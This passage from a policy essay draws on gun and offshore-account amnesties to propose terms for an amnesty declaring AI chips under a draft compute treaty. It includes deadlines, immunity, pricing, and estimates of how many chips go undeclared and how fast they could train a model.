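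An owner who is fully forgiven for one offence can still be liable for another, such as theft, unpaid tax or an export violation. The 1968 law tried to limit this risk by restricting prosecutors' use of the registration forms. It also barred ATF from releasing information about who had registered what, according to The Truth About Guns, a gun-rights website. Export disclosures offer much less reassurance, since a company must name everyone involved and may have to stop using the goods. This probably deters some companies, but there is no estimate of how many stay silent.

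Some people will come forward for protection alone. In New Zealand, people without a license or with guns that were already illegal got no money, but they still handed in 8.7 percent of the total. In Canberra, the state paid for surrendered guns, and nearly a third of them were unregistered. Comparing these two percentages doesn't show that payment draws out illegal goods, because they measure different things. New Zealand hadn't required owners to register most guns, so an unregistered gun there was usually lawful.

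American cities have gone further and offered anonymity. Reuter and Mouzos say organizers do this because people with illegal guns would otherwise be less likely to come. Police may check whether a gun was used in a crime, but they don't pursue the person who brought it. This removes nearly all of the legal risk, yet research they cite found that hardly any of the guns collected were the pistols young offenders favor, and many were in obsolete calibers. The usual payment was only about $50, which may explain this better than fear of prosecution does. Safety from prosecution was not enough to bring in the guns the police most wanted.

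Collateral exposure therefore probably deters some owners from coming forward, but this conclusion rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, because nobody counts the owners who stay away.

### Price

Payment has its clearest effect when owners have to give the item up. Canadian owners turned in 1,200 guns in 41 months without payment, then declared more than 67,000 in ten weeks when payment was offered. The increase is too large to be chance, but it overstates the effect of payment, because some owners had been waiting for the money and the second figure counts declarations rather than guns turned in. Still, even at a generous $2,000 per gun, federal spending by the end of September would cover about 29,000 guns, some 24 times the number turned in without payment.

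Canberra's older scheme, which paid for guns without banning them, collected less than a sixth as many in the city as the national scheme, which included a ban. This suggests that payment achieves much less without a ban.

When owners can keep the item, many declare it without being paid. In the unpaid New South Wales amnesty of 2001, owners registered about 93 percent of the guns they brought forward and surrendered the rest. Americans with offshore accounts paid to declare them. New Zealand's owners could keep some guns if a gunsmith permanently altered them, but only 2,717 had been altered by the deadline, roughly one gun in twenty. That may be partly because the option opened late and a rifle restricted to fewer rounds is less attractive than an unaltered one. Still, the contrast with New South Wales suggests that payment affects whether owners surrender or keep an item more than whether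 they come forward.

These cases offer little evidence on how much to pay, because no government tested different prices on similar owners. Assessors described most of the guns handed in under New Zealand's graded payments as near-new, while American city programs with low flat prices collected old ones. Pittsburgh, for example, gave gift certificates worth $50 for a handgun and $25 for a rifle or shotgun, and collected 7,184 guns in eight years. Owners seem to compare the offer with what the item is worth to them, but New Zealand had banned fairly modern rifles, so many would have been in good condition whatever the government paid.

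New Zealand also paid dealers only what their stock had cost them, while private owners got closer to the retail price. Police tried to block dealers from the public collection events, but the block failed at first, and about 20 percent of dealers handed in guns there as personal property, according to the Office of the Auditor-General. Police accepted that the guns were personal, and many may have been, but the higher price for private owners gave dealers a reason to claim stock as their own.

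Canada also capped its compensation fund, and the Government of Canada's *Firearms Buyback Program* page made compensation "subject to availability of program funds". If the trade association's estimate was right, the budget covered about a quarter of the guns. Owners declared faster at the end than at the beginning, even though those who believed the estimate had a reason to hurry. The people who did declare evidently weren't very worried about the money running out, but the cap may have deterred others from declaring at all.

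### Records, detection and trust

Length, immunity and price may matter less than circumstances that an amnesty's designers can't easily change. Prior registration is the obvious candidate, since the two reliable results above 90 percent both involve guns that police had on record. But owners surrendered only about three-quarters of Victoria's registered guns, and the guns that Canadian individuals declared amount to at most 62 percent of the registered stock. Canada's amnesty was still protecting owners who ignored the offer, so records seem to help most when owners will soon face a penalty.

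Even within New Zealand, the advantage of records is less certain than it looks. Excluding recorded guns, owners handed in or modified about 51,000 guns from an estimated stock of 40,000 to 225,000, which could be anywhere from 23 percent to all of them. They handed in or modified a higher share of the recorded guns unless the total stock was below about 69,000, which is possible but near the bottom of the estimated range.

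Britain's 1997 handgun buyback shows another limit of records. Owners needed certificates for handguns, so officials knew about the lawful ones. Reuter and Mouzos report that the buyback collected more than 162,000 handguns, yet the number of firearms on certificates fell by only 109,000. Some owners may have bought other guns, and some of the surrendered handguns may never have been on a certificate, but we can't tell from the totals how much each explains the gap.

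The evidence is better for the perceived chance of detection. The studies of American offshore accounts and of automatic bank reporting in Switzerland both found large effects by comparing the people most exposed to the new enforcement with people who were less exposed or not exposed. In each study, the two groups faced the same or nearly the same tax law and disclosure terms.

Political trust is harder to measure, but Canadian data allow a test. Public Safety Canada gives each province's share of the roughly 110,000 registered guns in the first ban, which can be compared with the declarations for each province published by the Government of Canada.

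| Province | Registered guns, first ban | Guns declared in 2026 | Declared per 100 registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 20,900 | 15,600 | 75 |
| Ontario | 42,900 | 27,487 | 64 |
| Alberta | 23,100 | 7,334 | 32 |
| Rest of Canada | 23,100 | About 17,200 | 75 |

The last column is good enough for comparing provinces, but it doesn't measure how complete the declarations were, because the declared guns include unregistered ones and models from the two later bans. Relative to the registered stock, Albertans declared less than half as many guns as British Columbians. The 2023 shares give almost the same result.

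Alberta and British Columbia had the same federal prices, deadline and amnesty, so these can't explain the gap between them. Alberta's law blocking collection is one likely cause. Hostility to the ban is another, though a province where more people oppose a ban is also more likely to pass such a law. If Albertans had declared at British Columbia's rate, they would have added about 10,000 guns, or about 15 percent of the national shortfall against the budgeted 136,000, so provincial obstruction can't explain most of the shortfall.

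Letting owners keep the item is also not enough by itself to get them to declare it. Owners of braced pistols could register them for free and keep them, but most didn't register, apparently because they thought the rule was illegitimate or expected a court to strike it down.

### Why none of this is an experiment

Several comparisons are within one country, which holds the national government and much of the legal background constant: Canberra before and after its extension, South Australia's shorter payment period against Victoria's, Canada before and after payment, the Canadian provinces, and the two routes for American account holders. New Zealand's recorded and unrecorded guns were also subject to the same law.

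Three choices can be compared only between countries: use immunity or full forgiveness, full market value or graded payment, and a total length of one month or one year. These comparisons are much weaker than comparisons within one country, because a difference between the United States in 1968 and Australia in 1996 could have many causes other than the amnesty terms.

Even in the domestic comparisons, owners were not randomly assigned to different terms. Canada introduced payment after more than five years of argument, when the remaining owners had already heard a great deal about the ban. South Australians could take their guns across the border. The Australian and New Zealand buybacks followed massacres, when public feeling was unusually strong, and came with advertising and tougher laws. To separate the effect of the money from these other influences, a government would have to stagger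 its offer, for instance by opening it in randomly chosen districts a few months apart.

Selection distorts the table as well. Precise completeness figures exist mainly where officials already had a list, and items on a list are the easiest to bring in. Suppose 80 percent of a stock is on record and 95 percent of that comes in, but only 10 percent of the hidden remainder does. True completeness is

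$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.78$$

A government that measures only what it has on record will report 95 percent. The error gets worse as the hidden share grows.

The columns also measure different things. The offshore figure is a share of dollars, the gun figures are shares of guns, and Canada's declared guns were still in their owners' homes when they were counted. Some of the stock estimates come from lobby groups or from the departments running the schemes, and both had an interest in how large the estimates were.

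### Which inferences are strongest

From strongest to weakest, the cases support these inferences:

1. People come forward when detection becomes more likely. Two studies with comparison groups found large effects, and the German bank data fit them. All three concern tax, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other goods.
2. Payment greatly increases surrender when owners have to give the item up. Canada's change was very large, even after allowing for owners who had been waiting for the money.
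3. More time achieves little if owners have no reason to use it. Canada's 41 months are good evidence of this. The evidence that a few extra months help stragglers is thinner, and comes mostly from a few hundred guns in Canberra.
4. Local opposition can substantially reduce participation on identical terms. The gap between Alberta and British Columbia is hard to explain otherwise, but how much of it came from the provincial law and how much from owners' own views is unknown.
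5. Existing records raise completeness, especially if enforcement is due to begin. Canberra and New Zealand fit this, but so few places had good records that one more case like Victoria would weaken it.
6. Owners declare more readily if they can keep the item. The 2001 amnesty in New South Wales points this way. But most of the banned guns had already gone, so its owners had an unusually easy choice.
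7. Broader immunity brings in more people with something to hide. This is plausible, and New Zealand's unpaid surrenders show that protection is worth something to some owners. No case shows how many more would come forward if it also covered theft, tax or smuggling.
8. A higher or better-graded price produces a fuller count. Economic theory predicts this for surrender, but no government in these cases varied its price in a way that would test it.

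## An amnesty worked out for AI chips

Most AI chips should be easier to count than rifles or foreign bank accounts, because a few companies design them, sellers know who bought them, and a handful of owners hold most of the stock. The difficulty is the small remainder held by smaller owners, who can sell their chips abroad at a large profit. Someone could also pool these chips into a dangerous cluster. An amnesty's terms should therefore suit small owners.

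### How chips differ from guns and bank accounts

The five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nobody can make these chips at home, as some Americans did with machine guns, so the designers' combined sales records should cover nearly every AI chip in use.

Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. In Australia, by contrast, at least 467,000 people owned a banned gun.

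The other 29 percent belongs to a much more varied group. Epoch AI lists dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that want their own hardware, and scientific laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so the duty to declare it would fall mostly on their cloud providers. Ownership is sometimes unclear, because a technology company may share a data center with its developer and outside investors, and lenders may hold the chips as collateral. A register could avoid disputes over ownership by requiring whoever runs the machines to declare them and letting one declaration protect everyone with a stake in them.

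An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and a data center typically draws about twice as much power as its chips. A site with 100,000 chips therefore needs around 200 megawatts, which is very hard to hide. But 24 H100s, at 700 watts each, need only about 34 kilowatts on the same assumption, which a university building could probably supply without anyone noticing.

Prices are harder to estimate. The H100 cost about $34,000 when Nvidia released it in 2022, and the treaty drafters' figure for mid-2025 implies a price of about $31,000. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* reports that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024 and then became much cheaper.

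Chips are expected to lose value quickly. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that a new generation every 12 to 18 months lowers the price of older chips. A shortage interrupted this decline in 2026. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as the main limit on new computing capacity, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a recovery in rents after most observers had expected a steep fall. By September an H100 cost $3.28 an hour to rent, 22 percent more than a month earlier, as 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Then, at the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. An H100 will probably be worth much less in five years, but an official setting a price for next month could easily be wrong by a fifth.

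Owners can also sell quickly. One organized market for used chips opened in July (SiliconANGLE, *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*, 2026). The best prices are in China. Servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips sell there for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, 2026). Even five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price there, to as much as $82,000 (James, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, 2026).

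A new rule can set off a wave of sales. Thousands of Nvidia B300s reportedly went on sale after the United States moved to restrict indirect access to its chips (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). One vendor in Shenzhen told a newspaper that it also sold to Russians and Iranians. Announcing a chip register could have the same effect, which is another reason to collect sellers' records first.

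### Staged deadlines

The treaty drafters think states could probably find sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents within days or weeks, without the owner's help. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter, because smelters have power lines big enough to feed a hidden data center.

Since the largest sites are both the most dangerous and the easiest to find, the drafters offer a staged alternative to the single 120-day deadline. States would declare and centralize all data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, with further stages for smaller ones. A faster version in the appendix by Scher and colleagues starts with everything above 10,000 on the first day and reaches clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100.

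To chart how quickly this would cover the world's chips, they assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips. They fitted the distribution to data from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Data on supercomputers are probably a poor guide to how many clusters of 20 or 50 chips exist.

The drafters themselves warn that stages give states time to hide chips, but If Anyone Builds It defends staging by citing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not ban underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The warning matters most for mid-sized sites. An owner with 2,000 chips would need weeks to hide them, and a late stage would allow that time. The warning matters little for a site with 100,000 chips, which nobody can move unseen, or for one with 24, which somebody can move in an afternoon whatever the deadline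 is.

### An assumed count of one million chips

Suppose a country's covered clusters contain 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. Every figure in the first two columns of numbers below is an assumption.

| Type of site | H100-equivalents | Share declared | Declared | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (over 10,000) | 900,000 | 100% | 900,000 | 0 |
| Medium (100 to 10,000) | 80,000 | 97% | 77,600 | 2,400 |
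| Small (17 to 99) | 20,000 | 70% | 14,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 99.16% | 991,600 | 8,400 |

The 70 percent for small clusters is within the range that Reuter and Mouzos give for Australia's gun buyback. The overall 99.16 percent is higher than any gun scheme achieved, but 8,400 chips are still missing. Small clusters hold only 2 percent of the chips but account for 71 percent of the missing ones.

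The real numbers would be larger. The world's stock has passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If the same 0.84 percent were missing, that would be 126,000 H100-equivalents.

### How fast the missing chips could train a model

The draft treaty prohibits any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. To work out how long a cluster needs for this, the drafters assume that it calculates with 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed of 990 trillion operations per second, and that it achieves half of its maximum speed, which halves it again. Sixteen chips then take about two years:

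$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

The same arithmetic for 8,400 chips gives about 1.4 days:

$$\frac{10^{24}}{8{,}400 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds}$$

This is idealized because it treats the missing chips as one machine. They would actually be in a hundred or more places and belong to people who mostly don't know each other. Someone would have to find and buy them all, put them in one building, connect them with fast links and supply about 12 megawatts of power. Training across ordinary internet connections would be far slower. The drafters also describe their assumption about speed as optimistic, though realistic. A cluster of 8,400 chips is close to the size they think intelligence services could probably find. The 1.4-day run could end before inspectors arrived, but building the cluster would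 take much longer.

However, a buyer who collected only a tenth of the 8,400 chips could finish the prohibited run in two weeks, and one with 100 chips could do it in about four months.

The draft also has a lower cap of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for further training of models that existed when the agreement took effect. One undeclared cluster of 24 H100s could exceed that cap on its own in about seven weeks. The 16 chips that anyone may lawfully keep unmonitored could exceed it in 73 days, so even a perfect count of chips would not make the cap enforceable.

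### What it would cost to find half of the missing small clusters

If an amnesty raised the share of chips declared in small clusters from 70 to 85 percent, 3,000 more chips would be declared and 5,400 would still be missing. Overall completeness would rise only from 99.16 to 99.46 percent, but the number of missing chips would fall by more than a third. At about $31,000 each, the additional chips would be worth $93 million.

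A buyback would cost much more than that, because the state can't tell which owners would have declared anyway. If it paid full price for all 17,000 chips in the declared small clusters, it would spend $527 million, or about $176,000 for each additional chip. It could pay only owners who declare late, but then nobody who knew about the offer would declare on time.

Letting owners keep their chips is far cheaper. If the state paid an assumed $2,000 a chip to move small clusters into monitored buildings, moving 17,000 chips would cost $34 million, or about $11,000 per additional chip. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to reach 85 percent. The 2001 registrations in New South Wales suggest that many small owners will declare without being paid if they can keep the item, but the owners there had a cheap and lawful use for it.

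The amnesty would do little to slow a training run that used every missing chip, since 5,400 pooled chips would still need only 2.2 days, but nobody is likely to collect them all. If small clusters average 40 chips, the number of hidden ones falls from 150 to 75. Inspectors would have fewer to find, and anyone trying to assemble a secret cluster would have fewer people to buy from.

### Model terms in plain words

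These terms assume that the government has already collected sellers' records. The numbers are rough starting points.

1. Owners of sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents get no extra time after their declaration deadline. Owners of sites with 100 to 10,000 get 30 days, and owners of smaller clusters get 90. What counts is the size of the site on the day the treaty text became public.
2. Owners who declare within that time pay no penalty for being late. Prosecutors may not use the declaration, or any evidence they derive from it, against the owner or the owner's staff over how they obtained or held the chips. This protects companies and universities as well as individuals.
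3. The protection does not cover people who smuggled chips for profit, false or partial declarations, forbidden training runs, or sites that belong to a government. It also does not cover a site that inspectors had already named in a letter to its owner.
4. For a surrendered chip, the state pays the average price that buyers paid for that model in the three months before the treaty text became public, adjusted for how the chip performs in a test. The payment falls by 7 percent of that price each month after the declaration deadline.
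5. The state pays only for chips that the owner bought before the text became public, and never pays more than the owner did.
6. Owners may keep their chips under monitoring or surrender them. The state pays to move small clusters.
7. After the amnesty closes, an owner who comes forward pays 5 percent of the chips' value in the first month, rising by five points a month to 20 percent. An owner whom inspectors find first loses the chips and pays twice their value in the first year, or four times their value after that.

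### Objections to the time limits, immunity and exclusions

Giving smaller sites longer to declare gives owners a reason to split their sites. An owner who divided 2,000 chips into lots of 90 would gain 60 days. Basing the deadline on a site's size at an earlier date prevents this for chips in the sellers' records, but not for smuggled chips, whose original grouping is unknown. The owners of smuggled chips, however, had probably hidden them before the amnesty opened.

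Ninety days may also be too short for owners who haven't heard of the rule. If a fifth of those still unaware find out each month, as in the earlier example, only about half will know by the deadline. A government can speed this up by writing to every buyer on the sellers' lists, which nobody could do for machine guns in 1968. These letters would not count as the letters in term 3, which have to name a particular site.

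Prosecutors would object most to the immunity, because it invites disputes over which evidence came from the declaration. Before the amnesty opens, they could deposit the evidence they already have with a court, which would prove they had it before any declaration. They would still lose some cases against buyers of smuggled chips, and the government has to decide whether a fuller count of chips is worth losing those cases.

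For smuggled chips in China, the treaty could let inspectors share serial numbers with the United States but not the names of the people who declared the chips. American officials could then look up the first buyer of each chip and investigate whoever diverted it. But the diverter might name the Chinese customer, who would therefore need a promise of immunity from the United States as well as from China.

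The exclusions leave out some of the owners whom inspectors most need to find. Someone who has already carried out a forbidden training run has no reason to declare under these terms. But forgiving the run would remove the penalty for what the treaty is meant to prevent, and such an owner probably wouldn't accept monitoring anyway. The other exclusions should at least be easy to understand, because an owner only has to check whether a letter has arrived. Under American export rules, a company can lose credit for disclosing a violation because an agency secretly knew about it already.

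### Objections to the price and the purchase cut-off

Chip prices move so much that a price fixed on one date will soon be wrong. A price that followed the market would be fairer, but owners could wait for a better price. The law would also have to name the source of its market price, because measures differ. In October 2026, the rent of an H100 was $2.74 an hour in one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rent was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

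The monthly reduction has to be steep because a chip earns money while its owner waits. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 in constant use brings in about $2,000 a month before costs. A reduction of 3 percent on a $31,000 chip would be $930, so the owner would still gain by waiting. A reduction of 7 percent would be $2,170, slightly more than the chip earns. At the advertised rent, however, the chip would earn about $2,580 a month, and even 7 percent would be too little.

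The government could not sensibly match the price smugglers can get. If H100s sold in China at five times the American price, as the B300 servers do, 24 of them would bring $3.7 million, compared with $744,000 from the government. A higher offer would encourage people to import chips to sell to the government. Preventing smuggling therefore has to depend on export checks and on the treaty's requirement that buyers in member countries declare what they buy.

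A fixed price also attracts traders if the market falls. If used H100s dropped to $22,000 while the state still paid $31,000, someone who bought 1,000 of them could make $9 million. The purchase cut-off is meant to prevent this, but negotiations leak, and traders might buy before the text is public. Capping the payment at what the owner paid removes their profit. The cap is hard on an owner who has lost the invoice, although the seller's records could replace it. Owners of smuggled chips without papers would get only immunity and the right to keep the chips. Some New Zealanders gave up illegal guns on worse terms, since they couldn't keep the guns.

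### Objections to keeping chips and to rising penalties

After a late declaration, inspectors have the chips' serial numbers, the chips are in a monitored building, and the owner has to give notice before moving them. These safeguards might reassure a rival government that doesn't want chips left with people who have already broken the rules. Inspectors could also visit late declarers more often in the first year. Requiring owners to surrender their chips would reduce the risk from each declared chip, but fewer chips would probably be declared.

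Owners who can choose will surrender their oldest hardware, which raises the cost of the buyback slightly but doesn't affect the count. Chips that secure a loan are a bigger complication, because the state would have to get the lender's agreement and might have to pay the lender first.

The late fee has a more serious drawback, because it keeps out the owners who feel safest. Take the earlier owner with $500,000 of chips, who would lose them and pay another $1 million if caught. At the 20 percent maximum, the fee is $100,000, so coming forward is worthwhile only if the owner puts the chance of detection above 6.7 percent:

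$$\frac{100{,}000}{1{,}500{,}000} \approx 0.067$$

When the fine rises to four times the chips' value, the threshold falls to 4 percent. Most of the increase should therefore fall on owners whom inspectors catch, and the fee for coming forward should stop at 20 percent. The IRS received few disclosures under its harsher terms after 2018, which suggests that a higher fee would discourage owners from coming forward. Charging no fee would bring in more late owners, but it would also leave owners with no reason to meet the closing date.

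Owners have to believe that the amnesty will end on its closing date. The legislature should write the date and the fees into the law, so that a minister can't keep extending the amnesty the way Canada's government did.

### How to estimate what the declarations missed

Public figures are much too rough to show that 8,400 chips are missing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges that mostly run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. For a stock of one million chips, that is roughly 670,000 to 1.5 million. Epoch also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, and it counts a sale when the chips reach the chipmaker's immediate customer, often a server assembler, which can be months before anyone uses them.

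Comparison is also harder because Epoch converts chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, while the draft treaty uses their 16-bit speed. And the stock grows so quickly that an estimate for March can't be compared with declarations made in June. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

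A government with the sellers' records can do better by matching individual serial numbers. It lists every chip sold in the country before a fixed date and removes those that owners have declared. In the example, suppose that sellers' records cover 1,030,000 H100-equivalents and owners have declared 991,600 of them. That leaves 38,400 unmatched, of which only 8,400 should have been declared. The other 30,000 might be in groups too small for the rule to cover, or in transit, scrapped or abroad. The government can use the list of unmatched chips to decide where to look, but the total greatly overstates how many chips owners should have declared and didn't.

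Inspectors can then visit a random sample. Suppose the unmatched chips lead to 1,000 last known buyers who might have a small cluster, and inspectors find undeclared clusters at 30 of the 200 they visit. That is 15 percent, so the best estimate for all 1,000 buyers is 150 clusters. Because of sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 20 percent, which means 100 to 200 clusters, or 4,000 to 8,000 chips at 40 per cluster. If inspectors miss one in five clusters at the sites they visit, the best estimate rises to 188. If 300 random visits turned up no undeclared clusters, the rate would probably be no higher than 1 percent.

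The visits have to be random for this to work. Inspectors who go only to the most suspicious addresses will find more clusters, but they can't use the results to estimate how many remain elsewhere. Inspectors could pick some of each month's addresses at random and choose the rest as they like.

Convincing a foreign government is a separate problem, because it may suspect that the sales records are incomplete. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors check only limited samples of the sales data, to protect commercial secrets. They also expect that even most classified government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

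If a company in Malaysia bought a chip that was then smuggled and nobody declared it, an international body with every maker's list could still notice the undeclared serial number. The body would know that the chip was missing, but not which country it was in. The uncertainty is large, because Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 3 percent of the world's stock has been smuggled, more than three times the missing share in the example.

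To estimate clusters that no seller's record leads to, inspectors could use a method that biologists use to count fish. It compares two lists that someone compiled independently. Suppose the register has 350 small clusters, and the records of firms that repair servers show 100, of which 70 are also on the register. If the repair firms' customers are typical, the register covers 70 percent of all small clusters, and the total is

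$$\frac{350 \times 100}{70} = 500$$

That leaves 150 hidden. But owners who are hiding chips may avoid ordinary repair firms. If, as a result, 80 of the 100 were on the register, the method would give a total of about 438, with only 88 hidden. Inspectors should therefore treat the result as a minimum.
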